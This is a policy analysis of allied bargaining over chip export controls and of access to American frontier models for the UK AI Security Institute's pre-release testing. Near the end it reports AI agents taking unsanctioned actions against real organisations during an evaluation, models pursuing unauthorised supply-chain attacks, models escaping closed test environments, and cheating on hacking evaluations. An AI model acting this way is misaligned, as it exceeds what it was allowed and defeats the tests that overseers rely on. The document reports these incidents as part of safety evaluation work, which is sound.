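Support for the bill grew anyway, especially after allegations of Chinese spying connected with Nvidia. In November, the Dutch opposed it much more publicly. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November, The Hague Insider reported one of the government's strongest warnings yet (*Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act as Dutch Parliament rallies*, 2026). The cabinet also took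 its case to Brussels (DutchReview, *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML*), and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

In early December, the Dutch parliament argued in a letter to American lawmakers that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological advantage it was supposed to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten then announced his own appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

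As of 8 December, Congress had not passed the MATCH Act. Supporters had tied it to the annual defence bill, which Congress aims to approve before the end of the year. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, wanted the export-control measures in the defence bill passed without delay, according to Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Sjoerdsma planned to spend 9 and 10 December in Washington arguing against the act.

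The Dutch have appealed to sovereignty, friendship and American self-interest, but they don't appear to have threatened to withhold EUV machines. Casteels observed in July that The Hague had sent a delegation to lobby instead of applying pressure of its own. The later campaign was louder but relied on the same methods. The lack of a threat fits Dylan's conclusion that such a threat isn't credible, even with ASML's largest export market at stake. If the bill is delayed until 2027, the Dutch may deserve some of the credit, but Gallego's stated objection was to the bill's breadth, and he still expected Congress to restrict exports of advanced chip technology to China.

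### What is left for safety talks

These negotiations were about China's chipmaking. Dylan's account doesn't mention testing AI models or the risks that should delay a release, and the MATCH Act's sponsors present the bill as a way to win the AI race. What the officials learned might still help safety talks, most obviously on compute governance.

The Dutch kept their own licensing in return for matching the American rules. Governments could jointly check who buys AI chips or rents large data centres in the same way, with each enforcing an equivalent rule at home. The Dutch and American governments also agreed on a definition of the restricted machines that was precise to a hundredth of a nanometre. An American interviewee credited the Dutch with a "small but smart set of officials" who could match the Americans on technical questions. Safety officials would find it harder to agree on a limit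 for AI models, because nobody has an equally precise measure of how dangerous a model is.

A chip agreement could also use monitoring records like ASML's to check compliance. In the summer of 2026, Lutnick told the company's executives that an EUV machine might have reached China. ASML denied it and said it could account for every machine through remote monitoring. But the incident showed that a supplier's own data doesn't necessarily settle an accusation.

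The officials who ran these talks are harder to draw on for AI safety coordination. CSIS reports that BIS has restricted travel to Wassenaar Arrangement meetings, cut back contact between its staff and foreign governments, and lost experts who negotiated earlier deals. Even a well-staffed BIS would be the wrong partner for shared evaluations, because CAISI does the testing for the United States. Contacts between export-control officials would therefore help much more with compute governance than with testing.

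Trust has suffered as well. The earlier talks left some resentment on both sides, over American pressure and over the machines ASML shipped in late 2023, but the Dutch kept control of their own licences. The MATCH Act has done more harm, even before any vote. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica partly to avoid further restrictions, but Congress continued to pursue the bill. A Dutch minister considering another American-led scheme, including one on safety, now has less reason to believe that joining will protect Dutch interests.

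ChinaTalk argues that people exaggerate this damage, because a few lines of export regulation matter much less than American threats to annex Greenland or leave NATO. That may be true of the alliance as a whole, but it is less convincing for the Netherlands, where the dispute concerns the country's largest company and has involved the prime minister, the trade minister and parliament. While Dutch leaders are asking Washington to spare ASML, they are unlikely to use much of their remaining influence to seek access to American models or a say in how companies test them.

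## How have Japan, South Korea and Taiwan used or lost their bargaining power?

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also control things that American AI companies can't do without, but none of them has tried to withhold supplies from the United States. They have bargained with their consent to controls on China and with money for American factories, mostly to seek lower tariffs and permission to keep doing business in China.

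### Japan

Japan's consent mattered in 2023 because Japanese toolmakers compete directly with American ones in etching and deposition. The US export controls of October 2022 had pushed American companies out of part of the Chinese market, and Tokyo Electron could have taken their customers. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* argues that the controls could have "backfired disastrously" in the longer run if Japan and the Netherlands had filled the gap. In late January 2023 both countries agreed to join the controls, although some officials preferred to call it an "understanding".

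Park (2026) writes in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that some Japanese policymakers and industry leaders feared provoking Beijing and hurting companies with many Chinese customers. The government nevertheless began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, under rules that didn't name China. Three weeks before the rules took effect, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. This was the kind of response Tokyo had feared, though it wasn't a punishment for Japan alone, since the Chinese licences applied to buyers everywhere and came after the Dutch rules as well.

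Neither Japan nor the Netherlands ever matched every American control, according to Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, writing in War on the Rocks. For example, they did not forbid their citizens to work in advanced Chinese chip factories. Japanese companies could also keep servicing their machines in China.

At least in public, Japan was a more willing partner than the Netherlands, but it apparently gained no more from it. Both countries kept their own licensing systems, and Washington exempted both from its December 2024 equipment rule, but did not exempt equipment from South Korea or Taiwan. This suggests that Washington rewards allies for adopting equivalent controls, but gives them nothing extra for doing so without complaint. The MATCH Act would threaten the Japanese and Dutch exemptions.

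Cooperation on chips hasn't protected Japan in other disputes either. In 2025 it promised to invest $550 billion in the United States as part of a trade deal. One of the first projects is a $33 billion gas power station in Ohio, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact sheets*. In July 2026 the White House put new duties of 10 to 12.5% on imports from 60 economies, citing their failure to keep out goods made with forced labour. *Japan, Korea, and Taiwan face fresh 10-12.5% US tariffs* (Hsiao, 2026) lists Japan, South Korea and Taiwan among them. Japan may have won other things in private, and it relies on American forces for protection against China in a way the Netherlands doesn't.

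Nothing public about the 2023 understanding concerns the safety of AI models. A non-binding technology agreement from October 2025 comes closest, as it mentions cooperation between CAISI and Japan's AI safety institute on measurement and standards. South Korea signed a similar agreement the same week. Neither agreement made the supply of tools or memory depend on this cooperation.

### South Korea

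The United States didn't need South Korea's consent to restrict sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, because Korean memory makers use American tools and US law could therefore cover their sales. It imposed the restrictions on 2 December 2024, in a package that also blacklisted 140 companies and widened the foreign direct product rule, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*.

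The restriction mattered a great deal to China. Li, Anderson and colleagues, in *South Korea and the HBM Bottleneck*, a student policy paper, cite the industry analysts SemiAnalysis, who estimated that a lack of this memory would hold Huawei's output of its Ascend 910C AI processor to about 300,000 in 2026, when it could otherwise exceed 5 million. But Samsung reportedly sold China about 7 million stacks of memory in the month between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement. SemiAnalysis reckoned that 13 million stacks were enough for 1.6 million Ascend processors, so that month's sales would supply about

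$$7 \times \frac{1.6}{13} \approx 0.86 \text{ million}.$$

That is almost three years of Huawei's production at the restricted rate. If the estimates are roughly right, the delay undid much of the rule's early effect, similar to how ASML's late shipments weakened the Dutch rule.

The other dispute is about Samsung's and SK Hynix's own factories in China, which need American equipment. Washington first exempted them from its October 2022 export controls for a year, then gave them open-ended permission as "validated end users". Suppliers could then ship to the factories without a separate licence each time. Washington revoked that permission in August 2025, and Li and colleagues report that the Commerce Department did not intend to license any expansion or upgrade. The companies then received approval for 2026 only. Yearly approval would give Washington a chance to ask for something at each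 renewal.

Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, reported in August that Samsung and SK Hynix were spending more on equipment for their factories in China through 2027, although access to Western tools was becoming less predictable. The lines they are upgrading make NAND flash, which stores data in phones, computers and data centres, rather than the high-bandwidth memory used in AI processors.

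In October 2026 SK Hynix tried to use planned American factories as leverage. Its subsidiary Solidigm planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, and possibly $100 billion over time. According to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix reportedly playing hardball with Trump admin over 3D NAND fab*, the investment was conditional on Washington letting SK Hynix ship more chipmaking equipment to China, where income from its Dalian plant would help pay for the New York plants. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, wrote that the Commerce Department was reluctant because the equipment might expand or upgrade Chinese production. Time was also short because a tax incentive had a year-end deadline, as Wang (2026) noted in *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan*.

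On 4 December Solidigm dropped the New York plan. A spokesperson for the state's governor said it was unfortunate that the Trump administration "could not clear a path" for the investment. The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) also cites a source who said a slowdown in the NAND market contributed, so the missing licences probably weren't the only reason. Solidigm says it is still looking at sites worldwide.

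SK Hynix carried out its threat and gained nothing. This is weak evidence about Korean leverage in general, because the company was offering something the United States could do without. American AI companies need Korean high-bandwidth memory, but there is no sign that SK Hynix used it to bargain.

The memory shortage of 2026 has helped Korean companies more than the Korean government. Li and colleagues report that prices for advanced high-bandwidth memory had already risen by more than 50% in a year by the end of 2025, and that buyers were securing future output through contracts lasting several years. Those contracts are lucrative, but they commit the memory to its buyers, so Seoul would have to make its own companies break them to withhold any of it. The shortage has also attracted American demands. Chang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix in Washington's crosshairs over memory fabs*, described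 growing US scrutiny of both companies for expanding at home. Part of the shortage is already over. NAND prices fell across all product lines in November, and the research firm TrendForce expects a surplus in 2027. High-bandwidth memory won't necessarily become plentiful soon, but SK Hynix made its demand in the NAND market, where its position was weakening.

South Korea's government has been hedging by relying on the United States for security while keeping China as a customer and supplier, and both sides want it to stop. The Washington think tank ITIF, in *South Korea Should Choose Friends Over Foes for Semiconductor Production* (2025), wants South Korea to buy fewer raw materials from China and restrict some advanced exports. Lee describes how China's state-run *Global Times* used the Dalian dispute to urge Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. Siding with the United States wouldn't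 necessarily spare Korean companies. In November 2026, Washington sharply narrowed a fast track that chipmakers had used for orders from designers in third countries, to stop Chinese companies from buying through shell companies there. The Korean newspaper ETNews (2026) expected the change to hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms.

### Taiwan

The United States asked Taiwan to have its companies build factories on American soil. On 15 January 2026 the two sides signed a memorandum under which Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in the United States and Taiwan's government would guarantee another $250 billion in credit. In return, the general US tariff on Taiwanese goods would fall from 20% to 15%.

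The terms for chips are more intricate. The United States can impose tariffs on national-security grounds under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* explains how investors would avoid them. While a Taiwanese company builds American capacity, it may import up to 2.5 times that capacity free of these duties. Once it finishes, the limit drops to 1.5 times. A company with American plants that make 100,000 wafers a year could then also bring in 150,000 from Taiwan, so the American share of its duty-free supply would be

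$$\frac{100{,}000}{100{,}000 + 150{,}000} = 40\%.$$

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said he wants 40% of Taiwan's supply chain in the United States. That figure may match the quota only by coincidence, since the quota covers only what Taiwan sells to America. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that Lutnick's target would not be met and that Taiwan would still make about 80% of 5-nanometre and more advanced chips in 2036, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan commits to investing US$250 billion in U.S. chip sector* (2026).

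A broader trade agreement followed in February. Taiwan agreed to remove or reduce 99% of its tariff barriers and planned to buy about $85 billion of American fuel, aircraft and power equipment by 2029. The US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* covers products as specific as bison meat and pet food but doesn't mention testing AI models. The agreement does include other safety rules. Taiwan will accept cars built to American safety standards and medicines approved by the American regulator, without further requirements. This shows that a trade deal can include safety rules, although in this case the weaker side accepted the stronger side's rules.

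Taiwan has been quicker to deliver than the United States. In July TSMC added $100 billion to its plans in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion and 12 factories and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). TSMC might have built much of this anyway, because its American customers want more chips. Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026) reported that in September Lutnick expected Taiwan to announce another $20–30 billion.

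Taiwan's promised chip preferences remained unsettled for months. In June Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun was still asking Washington to agree on quotas and exemptions before imposing any new chip tariff, which she said should come "the later the better" (CNA, 2026). By late August the existing 25% American duty on chips exempted US data centres, but Washington had not published a review, due on 1 July, that could end the exemption (Stan, 2026). Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reported plans for a broader tariff that would spare companies committed to American manufacturing. In November US trade officials proposed a separate duty of up to 15% on Taiwanese goods, excluding chips and servers, with an alternative of up to 25%. The Taiwanese broadcaster SETN reported that a hearing would follow in January 2027.

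Taiwan holds back its newest technology. Under what officials call the N-1 rule, the manufacturing processes TSMC uses abroad must be at least one generation behind its best. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'* traces the rule to Article 22 of the amended Industrial Innovation Act. The government has also considered requiring a two-generation gap, which could mean a lag of two to four years and might slow TSMC's expansion in Arizona, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban*. After TSMC's July announcement, the cabinet said it would work to keep the most advanced technology in Taiwan and pointed to 13 more plants TSMC planned to build there (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*, 2026).

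These limits rest on the idea of a "silicon shield", which holds that if the world can't do without Taiwan's factories, China will hesitate to attack and the United States will have a strong reason to help. Critics of the Arizona investments fear that each new American plant weakens that reason. Cheng calls the investments an extension of the industry, not a relocation. The shield was never certain to work, though. China claimed Taiwan long before TSMC existed and might accept a huge economic loss to take it. American controls also already keep the best AI chips made in Taiwan out of China, so China would lose less than it once would have if the factories stopped. But as long as Taiwan's leaders believe the factories help keep the country safe, they will be very reluctant to use that influence for anything else.

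Taiwan's diplomatic status also limits what it can ask for. The United States ended formal relations in 1979, so the two sides signed both of this year's agreements through unofficial offices, the American Institute in Taiwan and its Taiwanese counterpart. China treats Taiwan as a province and objects when Taiwan takes part in international bodies as a state. Taiwan has had no seat at the United Nations since 1971, and it belongs to neither the Wassenaar Arrangement nor the network of government testing institutes. It joined the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", so governments can find a way to include it when they want to. Otherwise Taiwan has to copy rules that others have negotiated or reach its own understanding with Washington. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its export-control list, which shows that it can align with its partners without a vote.

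### Does Washington have to compensate its allies?

Park thinks controls will last only if the United States acknowledges and offsets the unequal costs they impose on allies. Washington can't substantially slow China without the countries that make memory and chipmaking tools, and companies in those countries rely on Chinese customers much more than a shared policy assumes, so their governments have to defend the controls at home for years. Park says this is harder when American officials disagree about whether Nvidia should sell to China. Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which returns to CoCom's history, also treats controls on China as the more difficult case.

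American pressure has worked so far without compensation. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of their chipmaking tools, Korean companies lost the Chinese market for high-bandwidth memory, and none of these controls has collapsed. Washington did subsidize Korean companies, with up to $458 million for SK Hynix in Indiana and a preliminary award of up to $6.4 billion for Samsung in Texas, but the money was for building factories in the United States, not to compensate for lost sales in China.

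The reply is right about whether allies sign up, but Park's argument is stronger on how well they then comply. Samsung's last month of sales, ASML's generous licences and the continued servicing of machines in China all weakened controls that formally stayed in place. Li and colleagues predict that uncompensated controls will erode through political resistance or gradual non-compliance, which fits the evidence better than a sudden break. Gradual non-compliance matters even more for AI safety, because a government could comply with a testing agreement on paper while its institute does very little.

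| | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington asked for** | Limits on tools for China; investment | No high-bandwidth memory for China; no growth of Chinese plants; American factories | American factories; purchases; open markets |
| **It gave** | Its own controls from July 2023; $550 billion pledge | Sales to China, under American rules; investment | $250 billion of investment and as much in guarantees |
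| **It received** | An exemption from American equipment rules | Subsidies for American plants; yearly permits for Chinese ones | A 15% tariff cap; promised chip quotas |
| **It held back** | Limits on servicing and on its citizens' work | The New York plant, which SK Hynix dropped | TSMC's newest processes |
| **AI safety in the bargain** | Non-binding cooperation on measurement | Non-binding cooperation on measurement | None in the published terms |

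### What a safety bargain would need

A government that wanted to trade supply for safety commitments would do better to offer or delay something new than to threaten existing deliveries. Taiwan has kept this option without ever having to stop a shipment. For example, it could let TSMC bring a newer process to Arizona a year early if Washington agreed to share the results of model tests.

An ally would also have a better chance if it asked for something that doesn't conflict with American policy on China. SK Hynix wanted the US government to loosen a control that the government cared about more than a factory in New York. The United States would give up much less by sharing test results or advance notice of a dangerous model, and an uncertain threat can sometimes be enough to win a small request.

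Taiwan's experience is most useful as a lesson in timing. TSMC committed its money before the tariff terms were settled, and no later government in Taipei can easily take back a half-built factory. A country in the same position could deliver its side of the deal in stages. Taiwan's credit guarantees suit this better than TSMC's plants because the government decides when to issue the guarantees, while companies decide when to build.

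Allies will not win safety commitments unless someone makes safety a goal of the negotiations. Trade officials negotiated Taiwan's agreements, and SK Hynix negotiated for itself. Their job was to get lower tariffs and equipment licences. A government would have to tell its negotiators to accept a little less of either in exchange for a commitment on how American developers test their models.

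## Does dependence on American models help or hinder shared safety evaluations?

Britain already has something close to the safety commitment that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan haven't negotiated for. Leading American developers let its AI Security Institute (AISI) test many of their models before release, and the institute publishes much of what it finds. Britain got this access without controlling any AI hardware the developers need. But no one is obliged to keep providing it, and in 2026 the US government twice cut Britain off from new American models.

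### What joint testing achieved

The British and American institutes first published joint tests in late 2024. The AI Security Institute lists the earliest, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes a second, in December. Within a year, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving the British testers non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Testers who know how a safeguard works can look for its weak points directly instead of guessing where they are.

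The institute's best-known result concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and gave only to selected companies and agencies so that they could fix flaws in their own systems. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* starts with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

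These exercises test one skill at a time, so the institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates this would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

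With three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere between about 7% and 65%, at the 95% confidence level. The simulation was also easier than a real attack, because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had a way in. In May, a newer version finished in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The improvement could be luck, but the newer version also completed a second simulated network, which no model had done before.

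Without this work, other governments would have to rely on what developers say about their own products. The institute can also run the same 32-step simulation on models from different companies and countries. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly used it to test Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST reported that Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3's result was close to Claude Opus 4.6's in April, a comparison that helps a government judge how much capability it would lose by falling back on a Chinese model.

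The two governments still cooperated on the Kimi test after the June cut-off. But this was an easy case, since neither had a company of its own to protect.

### The network of institutes

Other allies take part in shared testing mainly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

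The Netherlands takes part only through the EU, but EU membership doesn't rule out a separate Dutch seat, since France has one. Germany has no seat of its own either, but it agreed a joint statement on AI safety and security with Britain in June 2026, and the Dutch government could do the same. Taiwan cannot take part through a larger member as the Netherlands does.

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In the summer of 2025, some members opposed a proposal to rename it (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). That December they accepted the present name, which drops the word "safety", and Britain became the network's coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). NIST describes American participation as a way to promote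 innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. The members who had objected may have accepted a more technical network to keep the United States in it, but the public accounts don't explain their decision.

The joint work has mostly been about methods. In July 2025 the institutes ran an exercise on testing AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) for risks such as fraud and leaks of sensitive information. According to AISI, the guidance they completed in Seoul a year later builds largely on existing work, most notably a NIST document. The guidance doesn't require anyone to give an institute a model to test.

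### The June cut-off

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use. Anthropic described Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had extra safeguards that blocked high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lacked them and was for a few trusted partners. The British institute had tested both before release.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", which included Anthropic's own foreign employees. RUSI reports that the order cited national security and followed a disagreement over a possible jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI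 access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) cites legal commentators who called the order the first use of export controls on a live AI service.

The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report, dates the shutdown to Friday 12 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) dates it a day later, possibly because of the time difference between Washington and London.

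The order interrupted defensive work as well as ordinary use. Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in healthcare, power and water, so they could look for flaws in their systems. It had also offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost that offer within days.

Britain's public response was cautious. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a Lords debate on 16 June in which a minister said the government was in touch with Washington and monitoring the situation closely. One peer asked whether Britain had sought confirmation that the United States would lift the order once Anthropic fixed the flaw. The minister replied that it wasn't for her to discuss American export-control decisions. Britain may have lobbied harder in private, but the clear reports of its lobbying date from the autumn.

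Several governments raised the matter at the G7 summit in Evian, France. Diplomats told Reuters that at a dinner on 15 June the governments discussed with Lutnick a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. The choice matters for safety testing because a list limited to companies might help a foreign bank protect its systems but leave out the government institute that evaluates the model. Britain and Japan are G7 members, and South Korea attended as a guest, according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). The Netherlands and Taiwan are not members.

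Leaders at the summit also met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. RUSI reports that nothing conclusive came of the meeting, apart from news that the White House and Anthropic were working on a way to assess how serious a model's flaws are.

The United States then restored access in stages, and sources give different dates mainly because they describe different stages. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) covers the first stage, on 26 June. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) covers the end of the controls on 30 June. Accounts that give 1 July refer to the day the public regained access to Fable 5.

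| Date in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 June | Anthropic disables it for everyone | Anthropic disables it for everyone |
| 26 June | Washington allows access for selected American companies and agencies | Still unavailable |
| 30 June | Washington lifts its export controls | Washington lifts its export controls |
| 1 July | Still limited to partners; Anthropic discusses adding foreign ones with the government | Available to the public worldwide |

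At Evian, allies had hoped to become trusted partners, but everyone on the list of 26 June was American. The end of the controls didn't bring immediate access to Mythos 5 either. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing it only in September, about ten weeks later, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

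Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. The *Financial Times* reported that the company hadn't given the British institute access beforehand, although comparable American organisations had it. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) called this the first time the institute had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged that it didn't have access. OpenAI, by contrast, had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it publicly in or shortly before September.

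Much of the early alarm rested on suspicion. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes concern inside Whitehall and the institute that American companies were becoming protectionist to please the Trump administration. Anthropic had given no reason for withholding the model from UK testers. Its announcement said only that Mythos 5.1 was available to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the government to add domestic and international partners.

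On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report. A senior American official said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

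This made the officials' suspicions look much more plausible. But it doesn't prove that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request, since the reports don't specify when the White House first made it. The early test of GPT-6 Astra is consistent with the American account, because US officials might already have finished reviewing that model.

Two days before the Politico report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the White House request to these models too, though neither company confirmed the link. The British institute could still test a model after its public launch, as any customer could, but by then it would be too late to fix a flaw before people started using the model.

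The White House soon relented. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that American developers could again share models with Britain before release, and the British government confirmed this the next day. The newspaper said that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. Narayan also credited a recent summit for ministers and technology executives, hosted by King Charles. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, described the decision as part of a softer American stance on international safety work, but the White House didn't immediately explain the change.

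Narayan was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

The promise was next tested in November, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a report on the model's capabilities by METR, an independent testing organisation, so Anthropic was still using outside evaluators. It is not publicly clear whether the British institute also had the model before launch.

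### How the American framework affects allies

The September request fits a wider American policy. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. RUSI explains that the US government sees a model before any other trusted partner, and that a classified threshold determines which models the order covers.

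Even without a ban, giving American reviewers access first can leave foreign testers too little time. Suppose a developer submits a model 30 days before its planned launch. If the American review takes 20 days, the British institute has ten left. A longer review might improve the American test, but if it takes all 30 days, the British institute has no time left unless the developer postpones the launch and risks losing customers.

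The government has also influenced who else gets a model. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, cites two people who said officials were choosing which organizations could use the latest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases. But OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 release at the government's request, and a company that has just seen a competitor lose two products overnight may find such a request hard to refuse.

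The rules behind these decisions aren't public. In September prominent organisations from the American left and right asked the administration to publish its security framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). If Washington turns down the Japanese institute under these unpublished rules, Tokyo won't know whether better security would have changed the answer, and it has no obvious way to appeal.

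By contrast, Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act publicly set out the European Commission's powers to request information from developers and evaluate their models. RUSI thinks this difference may be the central issue, because governments have good reasons to examine models but should do so on criteria that others can see. It adds that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because the office is a regulator.

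### The American security case

The White House has a good reason to want access to new models first. A model that can break into networks is a threat to anyone who hasn't yet fixed the flaws it finds. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), another Reuters report, reports that officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. Each additional organisation with access also gives spies another target.

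Testing can itself go wrong. The British institute has disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on) in that incident. The reported American explanations for the September request don't include the incident, but an official who knew about it would have had some reason to hesitate.

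The institute has since tightened its security and acknowledged that more work remains. Anthropic, an American developer, has had the same problem. The Next Web reports that in September the company reviewed four incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during tests that should have been closed.

The security case supports a short delay much better than it supports excluding the British institute. British testers look for the same flaws that would threaten American systems, and a developer can let them test a model on its own servers without handing over the weights. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and said the British institute had more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart. If he is right, the United States loses some testing of its own models by excluding Britain. Chatham House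 also argues that restricting foreign institutes' access does not make the United States readier for a global AI crisis and weakens the evidence governments would need to get through one.

### Does skill earn access?

In the more hopeful view, developers share models with the institute because it tests them well, which makes everyone safer. The British government told the Lords that the institute was one of only a few organisations with early access to both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Stan, Bloomberg describes the institute as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models.

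Comparing Britain with the EU gives this view some support. The EU has a far larger market and a law that lets it examine models, but its cybersecurity agency waited until September for access to Mythos 5, which the British institute had tested before the June launch. The institute's skill is probably only part of the explanation. It isn't a regulator, so a developer has less to fear from showing it a flaw, and Britain also has unusually close intelligence ties with the United States.

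But the institute was as skilled in September as it had been in April. It lost access because an American policy changed, or because a company anticipated what the US government wanted. Skill seems to make developers willing to share, but the US government can still prevent them from doing so.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects Washington to object more often. He called the loss of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come" and any British AI strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious". In this view, the US increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The reversal in October counts somewhat against this prediction, though Narayan's caution about permanence suggests that ministers haven't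 dismissed it.

The October result also shows that a dependent ally can win something by persuasion. There is no sign that Britain threatened to withhold anything, and it had little to withhold. It asked the United States to restore an arrangement that required little of Washington and gave it useful test results. Britain might have less success asking for something Washington valued more, such as a say in whether an American company may release a model.

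### Has fear of losing access softened the findings?

Judging by its publications so far, the AI Security Institute does not seem to have gone easy on developers, even though it has a reason to because it depends on their goodwill. In July 2026 it reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking abilities. On 28 September, while the White House request was still in force, it published a study in which GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to its list of publications. OpenAI had voluntarily given the institute early access to Astra only weeks before.

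Readers can't rule out that the institute softened these reports, because they can't see unpublished findings or deleted sentences. But the reports do show that the institute was willing to embarrass a company it relied on, even when its access was unusually fragile.

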